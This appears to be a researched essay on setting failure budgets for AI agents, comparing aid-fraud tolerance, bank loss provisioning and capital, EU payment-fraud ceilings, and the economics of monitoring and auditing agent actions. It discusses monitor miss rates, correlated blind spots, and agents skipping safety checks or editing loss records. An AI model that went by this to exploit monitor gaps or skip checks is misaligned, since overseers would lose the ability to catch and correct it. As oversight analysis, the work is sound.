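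Donors also depend on public trust. Taxpayers can't see whether food reached a village, but they read about it when someone steals it. The OECD's *Unpacking the Zero Tolerance to Corruption Principle* (2025), a policy brief for donor governments, describes officials' fear of a public backlash and notes that governments wanting to cut aid often point to corruption. A small theft can therefore cost future recipients much more than the sum stolen, and a calculation that counts only the stolen money omits that loss.

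Aid organizations also have a duty to recipients. A low average loss does not help a family that receives nothing, and nobody asked the family whether it would accept that risk in return for cheaper administration. GiveDirectly considers itself obliged to investigate for such people even when it is unlikely to recover their money.

These are strong reasons to respond to every known theft, but much weaker reasons to refuse any program in which theft might happen. The OECD separates three ideas that the slogan runs together:

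- **Zero tolerance for risk** means refusing to work wherever corruption might occur. The OECD thinks this would make aid almost impossible.
- **Zero tolerance for incidents** means treating any corruption as unacceptable. In its strict form, donors freeze funds or close a project when they discover a case.
- **Zero tolerance for inaction** means investigating every credible allegation and responding in every case, in proportion to its severity.

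The OECD recommends the third, the rule against inaction. An overseer can combine this rule with a failure budget because it applies only once someone has noticed a failure. GiveDirectly, for example, plans for some losses each year but still pursues the cases it finds.

Punishing incidents strictly also makes them harder to detect. The OECD and U4 both warn that staff and partners report less when they expect a report to close their program. In 2016, ICAI raised the same concern about the UK's zero-tolerance message. By 2021, it found that many British aid officials now understood the phrase to mean zero tolerance for inaction, but their partners often did not.

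### What stopping aid cost in Ethiopia

In March 2023 US officials discovered that people were stealing food aid on a huge scale in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia where a two-year war had recently ended. In one market in the town of Shire, they found enough stolen food for 134,000 people on sale. The US and the UN stopped food aid to Tigray. According to a UN memo reported by PBS, none of the region's 6 million people received food aid that May. In June the US and the UN extended the halt to the whole country.

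*Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025), a report by the Office of Inspector General at USAID, the US aid agency, concluded that gaps in monitoring and incident reporting had hindered the agency's ability to detect the theft. When USAID did learn of the losses, it cut off everyone who depended on the food.

The OECD brief attributes nearly 1,400 deaths to the halt, but the source it cites doesn't support that number. In that source, *USAID WFP food aid suspension in Ethiopia is neither humane nor moral* (2023), the Catholic aid federation Caritas Internationalis wrote only of "hundreds" of deaths from hunger. At about that time, Africanews' *Hunger kills hundreds after US and UN pause food aid* (2023) reported that university researchers had documented 165 hunger deaths in seven camps since the halt began. The OECD's number is closer to a later claim by an official in Tigray, reported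 in the BBC's *Ethiopia's Tigray crisis*, that at least 1,400 people had starved since the aid stopped.

Better evidence comes from a household census that health workers carried out in August 2023, described in Associated Press' *Researchers have verified 1,329 hunger deaths in Ethiopia's Tigray region* (2023). The count starts at the ceasefire of November 2022, so it includes some deaths from before the halt. But the census covered only 9 of the region's 88 subdistricts and 53 of its 643 camps, so the full toll was almost certainly far higher. In the areas studied, monthly deaths from all causes rose from 159 in March to 305 in July.

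DW attributed all 1,329 deaths to the aid cuts, while the Associated Press called the halt one factor. The halt very probably cost lives, possibly more than the OECD's figure, but no count separates its effect from the effects of the war and the theft.

The halt led to some reforms. The US and the UN wanted Ethiopia's government to give up control of food distribution, and the government agreed to changes before deliveries resumed that autumn. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, now works directly with communities to identify and register the people most in need. It is hard to know whether the donors could have secured these changes without stopping food for millions of people.

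The OECD also cites Mozambique, where donors stopped funding in 2016 after the government had concealed large loans. It says the resulting crisis cost nearly $11 billion, almost a year's national income. But the study it cites covers the whole debt scandal, so the funding freeze can't account for all of that cost.

U4 proposes that donors assess how serious a problem is, freeze only as much money as that requires, and adjust as the investigation goes on. They would cut off an organization that denies the problem or refuses to fix it, and might give extra money to one that cooperates. GiveDirectly did something similar after the Congo fraud, although slowly. It stopped payments in eastern Congo while continuing elsewhere, and a year later restarted with a single pilot village. Its auditors then checked each village before payments resumed.

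### Applying this to AI agents

A company that sets a failure budget for AI agents needs a limit for each deployment as well as one for the total, because an overall limit can hide a terrible result in one place, as GiveDirectly's did in Congo. In the invented deployment with 1,000,000 actions and 20 undetected failures a day, one small team might run 10,000 of the actions and have all 20 failures. Its failure rate would be 1 in 500, against 1 in 50,000 for the company.

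An organization using AI agents should also review its failure limit whenever it gives an agent a new permission or removes an approval step. GiveDirectly's failures in 2022 and 2025 all followed changes made for good reasons, and the charity could learn little about the new arrangements from its earlier loss rates.

Several monitors built on one AI model are like Congo's auditors in that whatever gets past the first may get past the rest. This can happen if the monitors share a blind spot, or if one manager can tell every reviewer to ignore a type of alert, even when the monitors don't conspire. The company can reduce the risk by using different models and by having auditors report to someone who doesn't depend on the agents' output.

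It also needs a lower limit on reported failures. If the invented company's monitor normally catches 80 harmful actions a day but catches only two in a whole week, the company should check the monitor before treating the drop as good news. If managers take an agent away from any team that reports a failure, teams that rely on the agent will learn to fix failures without reporting them.

Aid fraud and AI failures differ in how large the loss can be. GiveDirectly can't lose more money than it sends. It had set aside about $7 million for the Congo program and paid it out in instalments, so it could stop the next payment when it discovered the theft. It recovered only $11,500 from the thieves, but it could use other money to repay the families. An AI agent can, within minutes, do damage that far exceeds the value of its task. If it publishes a hospital's patient records, the hospital can't pay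 to make them private again.

Even when aid is cash, replacing what was stolen repairs only part of the harm. The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*, a reprint of reporting by The New Humanitarian, describes a mother of six who left her job and borrowed money because she expected a payment that never came. The lender took the title to her family's land, and her husband left her. GiveDirectly planned to send the missing payments but not to compensate anyone for losses like these. Its 0.5% limit also leaves them out, because it counts only the money stolen.

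## How do banks set money aside for losses?

GiveDirectly's fraud losses were below its 0.5% limit in most years but more than twice the limit in 2022. Banks' loan losses follow the same pattern, and banks prepare for ordinary years and bad years separately. They set aside provisions for the losses they expect on average, and they hold capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits, to absorb losses above that average in bad years.

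### Provisions for the losses a bank expects

Some borrowers default every year. A bank can't tell in advance which ones will, but it can estimate how many. Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the body that sets international standards for bank supervision, describes expected loss as a cost of doing business, which banks cover through the interest they charge and through provisions. The formula has three parts:

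**expected loss = probability of default × share lost × amount exposed**

Suppose a bank has made 100,000 loans of $10,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Each borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank recovers 60% of what a defaulting borrower owes, so it loses 40%. Its expected loss is 1% × 40% × $1 billion = $4 million a year, or $40 per loan.

The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical AI deployment. It has 20 undetected failures a day, each costing $5,000, so its expected loss is $100,000 a day, or $3 million in a 30-day month. The company could treat this loss as a running cost, like electricity.

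Accounting rules determine when a bank has to recognize expected losses. Under IFRS 9, an international standard in force since 2018, a loan can pass through three stages, which BIS's *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning* (2017) summarizes. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.) One of the $10,000 loans, running for five years at 6% interest with repayment at the end, might go through them as follows:

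1. **Stage 1.** From the first day, the bank provides for the chance of a default in the next 12 months. That is 1% × 40% × $10,000 = $40.
2. **Stage 2.** A year later the borrower's business is struggling, and the chance of default has risen to 5% a year. Because the risk has increased significantly since the loan began, the bank must now provide for a default at any time in the remaining four years. The chance of that is about 18.5%, so the provision jumps to roughly $740, before any discount for losses that lie years ahead.
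3. **Stage 3.** The borrower stops paying. The provision rises to about $4,000, and the bank calculates interest only on the other $6,000, which gives $360 a year instead of $600.

Whether a loan moves to stage 2 depends on how much its probability of default has changed, not on the size of the possible loss. According to ACCA, an accountancy body, banks must presume that a loan belongs in stage 2 once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless they can show otherwise. A loan can return to stage 1 if the borrower recovers.

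The older rule let banks wait to set money aside until they had evidence of a loss. According to BIS, the provisions banks made before the 2008 financial crisis were widely seen as "too little, too late". A company that sets aside money for AI failures only after an incident is following the older rule. To copy IFRS 9, it would increase its reserve at the first warning signs, such as a rise in flagged actions, before anyone had confirmed a failure.

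### Fraud ceilings that fall as payments grow

EU payment law gives an unusually clear example of tolerated failure rates that depend on the stakes. Someone who pays online must normally pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in two of three ways, using something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Shops lose honest buyers to such checks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore lets a payment provider skip the check for a payment that looks low-risk, but only if the provider's fraud rate is at or below a ceiling.

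The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) lists the ceilings. The last column below shows the card ceiling multiplied by the largest payment it applies to.

| Payments up to | Ceiling for cards | Ceiling for bank transfers | Average fraud on the largest card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

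Between €100 and €250, the ceiling on the card fraud rate falls about as fast as the payment grows, so the average loss per payment stays nearly the same. The rule is much stricter at €500. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the check for payments up to €250. A provider with a rate of 0.2% can't use this exemption for any payment. The exemption doesn't apply above €500.

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of that type over the past 90 days. It must count stolen money even if the money was later recovered. If the rate goes over a ceiling, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters over the ceiling, it loses the exemption for payments of that size, and it can use the exemption again after one quarter within the ceiling. Independent auditors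 check the method and the figures at least once a year.

Few limits on failure have such definite consequences, but the rule has two weaknesses. A provider can exceed the ceiling for six months before it has to stop. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has also confirmed that the calculation includes payments that went through strong authentication, so a large volume of these can keep the overall fraud rate low even when the rate among payments without it is high.

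The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives some reason to worry about this. Providers used the exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments that skipped strong authentication in 2024. Most exemptions for remote card payments had fraud rates above the 0.033% average for all card payments, possibly because thieves aim for payments that are likely to escape the check. The comparison is loose, since the average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer.

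A provider that skips the check is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorized. But customers still bore 38% of fraud losses across all card payments in 2024.

The ceilings remain in force while the EU replaces the law behind them. The Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, and Parliament has yet to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so the current regime should last until at least late 2028. New technical standards, including criteria for exemptions, are due 12 months after entry into force (Sartor and Orban, 2026, *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*) and could change the ceilings.

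### Capital for the bad years

Provisions and fraud ceilings both concern average losses, but a bank also has to survive years that are far worse. Supervisors decide how often they are willing to see a bank fail, rather than requiring enough capital to cover every loan failing at once. The Basel Committee points out that such a loss is extremely unlikely and that the money would be better used elsewhere.

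Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks that use their own risk estimates must hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence. Losses should exceed a bank's capital about once in a thousand years. This is in effect a failure budget, since it would allow an average of one failure a year among 1,000 such banks. The Basel Committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model itself, so the true protection is probably weaker than 99.9%.

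The capital covers unexpected loss, which is the loss in that one-in-a-thousand year minus the expected loss. Its size depends on whether borrowers default independently. If they do, good and bad luck largely cancel out across 100,000 loans. The bank expects 1,000 defaults and would have only about 1,100 even in the one-in-a-thousand year. Its loss would then be $4.4 million instead of $4 million, so $400,000 of capital would be enough.

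But borrowers don't default independently. A recession can put thousands of people out of work at once and also lower the value of the houses that secure their loans.

### How a shared cause changes the worst year

The Basel rules use a model by the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek in which a single shared factor, roughly the state of the economy, affects every borrower. It works in four steps:

1. Each borrower *i* ends the year with a financial position *X*ᵢ = √R × Z + √(1 − R) × *e*ᵢ. *Z* is the state of the economy and *e*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *R* is then the correlation between any two borrowers' positions.
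2. A borrower defaults if *X*ᵢ falls below a threshold. The bank sets the threshold so that the overall probability of default is *p*. For *p* = 1%, it is −2.33.
3. For any given state of the economy, only the borrowers' own luck still varies, and that is independent. In a large portfolio, the share of borrowers who default is therefore almost exactly the probability that one borrower defaults in that economy.
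4. The bank calculates this share for the worst economy in a thousand years, where *Z* = −3.09.

The result is

**share defaulting = N[(G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]**

where *N* gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and *G* is its inverse. With *p* = 1% and *R* = 0.2, this is N[(−2.33 + 0.447 × 3.09) / 0.894] = N(−1.06), or about 14.6%.

The table shows the share of borrowers who default in years of different severity. The average is 1% in every row.

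| Correlation | Median year | Worst year in 10 | Worst year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.04 (such as credit cards) | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 (home mortgages) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 14.6% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the bank would lose about $58 million in the worst year and need $54 million of capital. That capital is more than 100 times what it would need if the loans were independent, although the expected loss is $4 million in both cases.

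A higher correlation also makes ordinary years look better. Half of all years have a default rate below 0.5%, and about seven in ten are below the 1% average. A bank could have good results for a decade without learning much about how bad its worst year could be.

The correlations for credit cards and mortgages come from the rules. For companies, the rules prescribe correlations from 0.12 for the riskiest to 0.24 for the safest, before a reduction for small firms. The correlation for a large company with a 1% chance of default is about 0.19, so the example is realistic. Supervisors estimated these figures from default records in several large economies and from banks' own capital calculations.

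The model leaves out some risks. It assumes the portfolio consists of many small loans, so a bank that has lent a large share of its money to one company needs more capital than the formula gives. In a recession, defaults become more likely and banks also recover less from each one, so the Basel Committee requires more advanced banks to estimate their losses per default for a downturn instead of using the long-run average.

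### Copies of one AI model fail together

For AI agents, the shared factor is often the model. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. If one copy misunderstands a certain kind of instruction, the others likely will too. A faulty update can reach all of them on the same day, much as a recession affects all borrowers.

In the invented deployment, 20 undetected failures a day come to 600 a month. If failures were independent, the worst month in a thousand would have about 680. Suppose instead that the company updates its agents every month. In 99 months out of 100, the update works well and 300 failures go undetected. In the other month, every copy starts repeating a mistake that the monitor doesn't recognize, and 30,300 failures go undetected. The average is still 600 a month, but the bad month costs about $150 million, compared with $3 million for a month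 with 600 failures.

The company probably wouldn't see the danger in its records. It has about a 70% chance of going three years without a bad month. It would then believe it averages 300 failures a month, half the true figure, and might even relax its checks.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

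Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after allowing for factors such as accuracy. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in the study, so their errors may be even more similar.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Some of the correlation may have come from questions whose answers were already in the training data.

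Some of the similarity may also come from how researchers measure it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are harder than others, two unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. This matters a great deal for explaining why models agree, but less for an overseer, who suffers the same loss whether two monitors miss an action because it was hard to judge or because they had the same training.

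Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A monitor could miss an agent's errors in the same way. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions independently, only 4% get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% get through, three times as many.

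A shared model can still be the sensible choice for each company. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when they all use it, because their failures coincide.

These correlations can't go directly into Vasicek's formula because they describe quiz answers and forecasts, and an overseer needs to know how often agents cause harm in the same month. Bank supervisors had years of default records from several countries, but AI agents have a short history and their developers replace the models every few months. For now, a company has to choose a pessimistic correlation and test its plans against it.

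### What could serve as capital for AI failures

Capital has to be available in the same month as the losses, which rules out any reserve likely to fail along with the agents.

Backups can restore deleted or corrupted data, provided the agents can't reach them. If an agent has permission to change a database and its backup, one mistake can destroy both. The company also needs to practise restoring the data, or it may discover in the worst month that the backup doesn't work.

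Rollback means returning files, or the agents themselves, to an earlier version. It works well for code, where every change leaves a record. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a rollback can't recall an email or reverse a payment once a thief has withdrawn the money.

Spare reviewers are useful only if they have no regular work to do. After the bad month in the example, the company might want people to re-examine just 1% of the month's 30 million actions, which is 300,000 reviews. Its regular staff are already busy with about 10,000 flags a day, and a reserve with a fifth of their capacity would take 150 days. Extra AI monitors would be faster, but they would help only if they didn't miss the same things as the first monitor.

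Insurance spreads losses across many customers and works best when few of them claim in the same year. If an insurer's customers all use the same AI model, a single flaw could lead thousands of them to claim in the same week. The insurer would then need a lot of its own capital, or it would exclude such events from the policy. An AI developer's promise to compensate its customers has the same weakness.

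A company can also limit how much it has at stake, as a bank does when it refuses to lend too much to one borrower. If the company first gave each update to 5% of its agents and found the flaw before updating the rest, the bad month would have about 1,800 undetected failures instead of 30,300. Limiting the stake is often cheaper than holding a reserve against the full loss.

### Where the banks' method fails

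All these calculations depend on past data. Before 2008, many lenders and rating agencies estimated mortgage risk from years in which US house prices had mostly risen, and their models greatly understated how many borrowers could default together. Under Vasicek's formula with a correlation of 0.2, a bank has a one-in-three chance of going ten years without a default rate above 2.5%. If that record leads the bank to assume a correlation of 0.04, it will hold less than a quarter of the capital it needs. The Basel Committee therefore also requires stress tests, in which banks work out whether they could survive specific disasters.

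The method also fails if insiders hide losses. Nick Leeson, a trader at the Singapore office of Barings Bank, used an account meant for correcting small errors to hide losses from unauthorized bets on Japanese shares. In 1995 those losses reached $1.4 billion and bankrupted the bank. In 2008 Société Générale lost $7.6 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, used fictitious trades to hide how much he was betting.

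Hidden bets can make a trader's results look excellent. Suppose a trader secretly makes a bet each month that has a 1% chance of ruining the bank and otherwise earns about 1%. The bets earn nothing on average, but the trader has an 89% chance of finishing the year with a gain of about 13%, which looks like skill, and an 11% chance of bankrupting the bank. Until that happens, the accounts contain no losses that could be used to calculate a reserve.

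An AI agent that skips safety checks to finish faster could produce the same kind of record, even without intending to deceive anyone. The team running it gets credit for the speed, while the whole company bears the risk. A reserve based on loss records will be too small if the people or agents who cause the losses can also edit the records, as GiveDirectly's colluding staff in effect could.

Finally, a reserve protects only those who have a claim on it. Bank capital exists largely to protect the bank's creditors. An AI company's reserve might likewise keep the company solvent while outsiders go uncompensated, unless a law or contract requires the company to pay them. Even then, payment can't undo some harms, such as a patient's death after an agent's mistake leads a hospital to give a fatal dose.

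## How much auditing does a given budget require?

A reserve pays for failures after they happen, while auditing limits how many go undetected. To turn a failure budget into an amount of auditing, a company first works out what share of harmful actions it has to catch:

**required detection rate = 1 − (tolerated failures ÷ harmful actions)**

In the invented deployment, agents take 100 harmful actions a day. A failure budget of 20 a day therefore requires detecting 80% of them, and a budget of 40 requires detecting 60%. The number of reviews also depends on how many harmless actions the monitor flags.

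### Moving the monitor's threshold

So far, the invented company's monitor has flagged 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Suppose the company raises the threshold, the suspicion score above which people review an action, and the monitor then flags 60% and 0.1%. (This monitor is slightly better than the one in the earlier cost table, which caught 50% at the same false-alarm rate.)

| Per day | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
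|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 1,000 | 9,999 | 8,999 |
| Reviews | 1,060 | 10,079 | 9,019 |
| Cost of review | $5,300 | $50,400 | $45,100 |
| Undetected failures | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Cost per failure caught | $88 | $630 | $2,250 |

Halving the number of undetected failures takes almost ten times as many reviews. If $5 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time, the company needs about 13 full-time reviewers at the higher threshold and 126 at the lower one.

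By the marginal rule, the company should lower the threshold only if the 20 extra failures would do more than about $2,250 of harm each, on average. It should therefore lower the threshold if they average the $5,000 assumed earlier, but not if they average $1,000, even though the average catch costs only $630. These 20 failures may differ in harm from the average failure. If the monitor scores the most destructive actions highest, the failures it catches only at the lower threshold will tend to be milder.

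### Why most flags are false

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

**share of correct flags = b × d ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]**

If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, about 5.7% of flags are correct at the higher threshold and 0.8% at the lower one. Only about 1 in 450 of the 9,019 flags that the lower threshold adds is correct. For half the flags to be correct at an 80% detection rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 12,500 harmless actions.

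Reviewing a flag can be worth the money even if the flag turns out to be false. If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $5,000, a review pays for itself whenever the chance of finding a failure is above 1 in 1,000. The extra flags are above that threshold, but an action picked at random, with a chance of 1 in 10,000, is below it.

This reasoning assumes that the company can hire enough reviewers, but operators generally have to fit the threshold to the staff they have. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that AI developers have published. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarized the flags. People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged records, and at most about one in a million of all records. OpenAI's figures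 imply that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding runs received further review.

With so few human reviews, a more sensitive monitor mainly sends more cases to the AI filter behind it. The final detection rate depends on whether the filter picks the right 50 cases for human review.

### Why summary scores can pick the wrong threshold

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, an October 2026 paper, accounts for limited review capacity by capping the false-alarm rate at 10% and measuring what share of harmful runs each monitor flags under that cap. AI control evaluations also limit human audits to a small, fixed share of an agent's work, such as 2% in the 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues.

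A 10% cap on the false-alarm rate is high. In the hypothetical deployment, it would allow 100,000 false flags a day, which would cost $500,000 to review. Most of the monitors tested caught between 78% and 96% of one kind of misuse at that cap. Those results don't show how well they would perform at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the most that a company with 13 reviewers could handle.

The benchmark's developers reject one popular summary score, F1, because it depends on the base rate. It combines the detection rate *d* with the share of correct flags *s*:

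**F1 = 2 × d × s ÷ (d + s)**

The invented monitor shows how much this matters.

| Threshold | F1 if half of cases are harmful | F1 in deployment | Total daily cost at $5,000 per failure | Total daily cost at $1,000 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.75 | 0.10 | $205,300 | $45,300 |
| Lower | 0.88 | 0.02 | $150,400 | $70,400 |

F1 favors the lower threshold on a balanced test set and the higher one in deployment, even though the monitor is the same. It doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so it can favor the worse threshold in both settings. An overseer needs separate detection and false-alarm rates, measured at the threshold the reviewers can support.

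### Four ways to spend $5,000 a day

Suppose the invented company has an audit budget of $5,000 a day, enough for 1,000 human reviews. The number of failures it catches depends heavily on which actions people review.

**Random audits.** People review a random 1,000 of the 1,000,000 actions. They find one failure every ten days, and finding each one costs $50,000.

**The most suspicious cases.** People review 1,000 of the 1,060 flags at the higher threshold and catch about 57 failures a day.

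**Audits weighted by possible harm.** Suppose 90 of the 100 daily failures cost $1,000 each and the other ten cost $41,000 each, which keeps the average at $5,000. Suppose also that all ten serious failures occur among the 10,000 actions that touch live databases or customer records. For these actions, the company lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of harmless actions, as in the earlier table. Checking those flags takes 309 reviews and catches nine of the ten serious failures. The company uses the remaining 691 reviews for flags on other actions, which catches about 36 minor failures.

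A cheap check can decide which flags get a more expensive one. An AI reviewer rechecks all 10,079 flags from the lower threshold for 10 cents each, keeping 90% of the correct flags and throwing out 95% of the false ones. People then review the remaining 572 flags and catch 72 failures, for a total cost of about $3,900. The assumed rates are close to those in one published case, Anthropic's coding monitor, whose slower second stage kept about 89% of the first stage's correct flags and threw out about 95% of the wrong ones.

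| Method | Failures caught per day | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 0.1 | $500 |
| Most suspicious cases | 57 | $283,000 |
| Weighted by possible harm | 45 | $405,000 |
| Cheap checks first | 72 | $360,000 |

Weighting by harm catches fewer failures than reviewing the most suspicious cases but prevents far more damage. A failure budget that counted all failures equally would therefore favor the method that prevents less harm. The company could also combine weighting with cheap checks by sending flags on sensitive actions straight to people and letting the AI reviewer filter the others. That would catch about 66 failures and prevent about $426,000 of harm for the same $5,000.

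Several proposals for overseeing agents recommend weighting of this kind. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) borrows a method from the aerospace, car and medical device industries. It ranks flagged failures by the product of severity, probability and exposure, and sends the most severe ones to people. The score works only if its scale is roughly proportional to real losses. A severity scale from 1 to 5 would count a $41,000 failure at most five times as much as a $1,000 one.

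*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and leaves people to review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. This requires the company to know in advance which actions can cause serious harm. If it wrongly classed a dangerous tool as low-risk, people would review few of that tool's actions, however much damage the tool did.

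Random audits rarely catch rare failures, but targeted audits give no information about failures the monitor doesn't flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Random audits are also harder to predict, which matters if agents react to being audited. Estimating misses is slow, however. At the higher threshold, about 1 unflagged action in 25,000 is harmful, so 100 random reviews a day would find one missed failure every 250 days on average.

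### A test of selective auditing

Cheap checks also help when the costly auditor is an AI model. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses simple rules to choose which actions an AI auditor examines. The rules cover single actions, such as a type of shell command, and sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something outside.

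The researchers compared this with auditing every action, using 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 unsafe and 68 safe. Tokens, in the last row of the table, are the small pieces of text that developers use to measure and charge for AI model use.

| | Every action audited | Selected actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
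| AI audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Selective auditing used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing but missed seven more unsafe runs. The token saving is large and probably real. Selective auditing also had a lower false-alarm rate, but the difference was only four runs. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, it wrongly flagged eight (24.2%). Across both sets, it wrongly flagged 12 of 101 safe runs, about the same rate as full auditing.

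The test may also have been easier than real use. The researchers kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and an AI judge agreed, which removes many borderline cases. They also counted a run as flagged whenever the auditing model's safeguards made it refuse to examine the record.

The rules need careful tuning. With the untuned starting rules and instructions, the selective method detected only 37% of unsafe runs and still used 71% as many tokens as full auditing. An AI model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, and the researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

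**J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ starting token cost)**

The formula gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. Each day in the invented deployment, one more point of detection catches one more failure, while one more point of false alarms adds about 10,000 reviews, which cost $50,000. Equal weights would therefore suit a company that loses $50,000 from each failure. A company that loses $5,000 from each failure should give false alarms ten times the weight of detection.

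Whether full auditing is worth its price also depends on the base rate. If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, full auditing has to cover about 116,000 runs to catch one failure that selective auditing would miss. That takes roughly 3.8 billion extra tokens, or $3,800 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Preventing a $5,000 failure would justify that expense if full auditing raised no more false alarms than selective auditing. But if its false-alarm rate really is higher by the measured amount, people would also have to review about 6,800 more false alarms, which would cost $34,000.

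### Published error rates as implicit failure budgets

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for monitors that check their coding agents' actions before the actions run. The number of cases in each test is in brackets where the company gives it.

| Monitor and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overeager actions (52) | 17% | 0.4% of real traffic |
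| Anthropic: synthetic data leaks (1,000) | 5.7% | 0.4% of real traffic |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands in its study of paid testers (1,053) | 11% | – |
| Anthropic: Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% | – |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | at most 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | at most 0.9% of reviewed requests |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real incidents, but with only 52 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure, which improved from 12%, applies only to attacks designed to find the monitor's weaknesses. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of real requests to leave the sandbox that its reviewer refused, and some of those refusals may have been right. Trębacz and colleagues report that the miss rate for prompt injections rises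 to 9.8% when they include attempts to delete or tamper with data, although most of the added misses were not very serious.

Miss rates depend heavily on the test, so a company can't assume a published rate will hold for its own agents. In a stress test of 253 actions, Anthropic's monitor missed 81% of those it should have blocked, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

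By releasing these products, the companies accepted the failures that the monitors miss. If 100 of every million actions are harmful, Anthropic's miss rates of 5.7% and 17% would leave about 6 or 17 of them undetected. The real number could be much higher or lower, because neither company gives the base rate of harmful actions alongside its miss rates.

Anthropic's second stage cut the rate of wrong blocks by 8.1 percentage points but raised the miss rate by 10.4 points. At the invented base rate, that is about 81,000 fewer wrong blocks and 10 more missed failures per million actions. Adding the stage makes sense only if a missed failure does less harm than about 7,800 wrong blocks.

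Anthropic says that a wrong block makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way. If a retry costs 10 cents, the implied value of preventing a failure is at most $780. That seems low for an agent that could delete a live database. But the base rate may be lower than 1 in 10,000, which would raise the implied value, and wrong blocks can cost more than the retry.

The failure rate under manual approval matters too. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic monitor. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the result suggests that many people were already tolerating more failures than the monitor would let through.

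### Costs besides reviewers' pay

Approvals take up users' time as well as reviewers'. If the invented company's staff had to approve every action that left the sandbox, they would face 72,000 requests a day at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. At one minute each, approvals would take 1,200 hours a day, the work of 150 full-time employees. The agents would also have to wait for each answer. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate by Anthropic that its agent spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input.

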